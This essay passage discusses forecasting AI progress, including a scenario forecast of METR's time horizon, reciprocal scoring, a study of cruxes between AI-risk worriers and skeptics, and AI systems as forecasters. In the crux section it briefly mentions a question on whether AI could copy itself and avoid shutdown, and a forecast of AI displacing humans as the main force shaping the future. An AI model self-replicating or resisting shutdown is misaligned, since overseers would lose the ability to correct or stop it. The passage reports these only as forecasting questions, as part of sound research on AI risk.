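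AI systems that do research could change the trend much more. If growth in compute fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the same estimates imply that research labor would have to grow almost sevenfold a year to keep the time horizon growing at its old rate, compared with 1.6-fold for OpenAI's staff. Hiring can't achieve that, but AI systems might. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. Whitfill and colleagues exclude a runaway process of this kind, so their model is valid only until one begins.

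### A worked forecast

The following forecast of METR's 50% time horizon starts from 40 hours in November 2026 and combines three possibilities:

- Fast growth, with a doubling every 3.6 months, has a probability of 50%.
- Slow growth, with a doubling every 196 days, has a probability of 30%.
- A plateau, with slow growth for two years and none after that, has a probability of 20%.

The probabilities are judgments. Fast growth gets the most weight because growth has been close to that rate since 2024. Each line also has random error. The starting value has a standard deviation of half a doubling, which roughly matches METR's usual error bars. Yearly shocks have a variance of 0.5, the same illustrative figure as in the earlier error formula.

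| | November 2027 | November 2029 | November 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | 400 hours | 41,000 hours | 4.3 billion hours |
| Slow growth | 145 hours | 1,900 hours | 1.2 million hours |
| Plateau | 145 hours | 530 hours | 530 hours |
| Combined median | 240 hours | 7,900 hours | 64 million hours |
| Combined 80% range | 87 to 680 hours | 440 to 88,000 hours | 530 to 14 billion hours |
| Chance of more than 2,000 hours | under 1% | 66% | 84% |

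The top of the 80% range is 8 times the bottom after one year, 200 times after three, and about 27 million times after eight. The figures in hours for 2034 are meaningless, because 14 billion hours is seven million years of full-time work and nobody could time a person on such a task. Long before then, the forecaster should switch to forecasting whether the time horizon will pass a useful threshold, such as the 2,000 hours in a working year.

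The next table divides the variance of the combined forecast, measured in doublings, among its sources.

| Source of uncertainty | One year | Three years | Eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 19% | 3% | under 1% |
| Random shocks | 39% | 17% | 5% |
| Fast or slow growth | 42% | 42% | 31% |
| Whether growth stops | 0% | 39% | 64% |

At six months, the starting value and random shocks would account for almost 80% of the variance. At one year, the choice of slope would be the largest single source, but still smaller than the other two combined. Swapping the probabilities of fast and slow growth would lower the three-year median from 7,900 hours to 2,500. The swap would barely change the chance of passing 2,000 hours within eight years, because both slopes reach that level easily, but doubling the probability of a plateau would lower that chance from 84% to 67%.

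These shares depend on the assumptions, especially the assumption that a plateau can't begin for two years. An earlier plateau would matter at shorter horizons. A plateau could also follow fast growth, because fast growth would use up money and electricity sooner. This would raise the lower end of the long-range forecasts.

The forecaster can revise the probabilities as results arrive. If METR measures 400 hours in November 2027, the probability of fast growth should rise from 50% to about 81%. If it measures 145 hours, the probability should fall to about 19%. Neither result could distinguish slow growth from a coming plateau, because the two scenarios are identical until late 2028. A plateau matters most to the eight-year forecast, and METR's chart can't provide early warning of one, though data on investment, chip orders and power supply might.

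### Beyond ten years

At these distances, even the drivers' probabilities are guesses. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts as defense planners use contingencies, preparing for plausible and serious events without first agreeing on how likely they are. The RAND review also suggests choosing in advance which events should make people reconsider their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. The median of 240 hours for November 2027 is six working weeks, so the software event could happen within a year, at least on tasks that a program can check.

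Conditional forecasts can make long-range disagreements more precise. For example, an organiser can ask when human-level AI will arrive if compute grows half as fast after 2028. People who disagree about the overall date may agree once they make the same assumption about compute.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains that a conditional forecast doesn't necessarily give the effect of the condition. In Alexander's example, a party might win an election because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after its victory wouldn't show that the party caused it. Similarly, AI may progress faster in futures where chip spending is high partly because companies spend more when they see AI progressing.

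Long-range questions, conditional or not, need forecasters who are motivated to think carefully. The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring to motivate them, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains how it can work. Organisers randomly divide very accurate forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. The teams can learn within days how well they did. If they can't collude or settle on an easy guess, each team's best strategy should be to work out the right answer, because the other team is trying to do the same.

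Karger and colleagues regard reciprocal scores as imperfect substitutes for real outcomes. They would use these scores alongside ordinary scoring and trust them only where they reduced noise or bias or helped predict things that could be checked. This caution is justified for AI. If two teams had both given the superforecasters' 2.3% chance of AI reaching gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, they would have earned perfect reciprocal scores even though AI did reach that level by then.

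Forecasters can also look for early signs of the long-run outcome. Karger and colleagues suggest choosing short-range questions that each correlate strongly with the outcome but only weakly with one another, so that every answer adds information.

The Forecasting Research Institute searched for such questions in a 2023 project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, while the median skeptic gave 0.1%. The two groups spent eight weeks looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most.

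One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. For at least half of each group, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. For example, if a question has a one-in-five chance of being answered yes, a participant who starts at 25% might move to 6% if the answer is yes and to 30% if it is no.

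Such questions rarely settle disagreements, for a mathematical reason. Before people learn an answer, the average of the beliefs they might hold afterward, weighted by probability, should equal their current belief. If both sides give the same probability to each answer, neither can expect the gap between them to shrink, unless an answer would make them swap sides. A good question therefore needs the two sides to already make different short-range predictions, and the participants often didn't.

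Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were not strong cruxes, so more accurate trend lines would have done little to resolve this disagreement, which was mainly about what would happen after AI became very capable.

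### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now roughly match professional forecasters on short-range questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professionals from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. The professionals were ahead by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The latest gap is far too small to be statistically significant, but four of the ten professionals individually still beat every AI system.

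The same contest shows a limit of averaging forecasts. A team of all 274 AI forecasters trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding weak forecasters made the team much worse.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reached a similar conclusion using different questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that conclusion in *Not So Fast*. It objects that many of the questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, are unlike the novel problems its clients bring. It also suspects that the systems partly copy prediction markets, since an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but copying would be a serious problem for long-range forecasts about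 AI, because few of those questions have an active market to copy.

AI forecasters have done worse at predicting AI progress. Alexander writes that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and according to Todd, it did so in September. In a test about a year earlier, AI systems were also significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The Forecasting Research Institute is now studying conditional and causal forecasts with the strategy game Freeciv, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

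AI systems could make long-range methods more practical even if they don't improve accuracy. Ten yes-or-no assumptions about money, chips, policy and research produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a panel of people to forecast. An AI system could forecast all of them, and redo the forecasts each time METR publishes a new result.

No one knows how accurately AI systems forecast several years ahead, and back-tests can't easily measure it. Researchers can stop a system from looking up recent events, but not from remembering what it learned in training. A fair five-year test on questions from 2021 would need a model trained only on text written before then, and such a model would be much weaker than today's. Five-year forecasts from current systems can't be properly scored until 2031.
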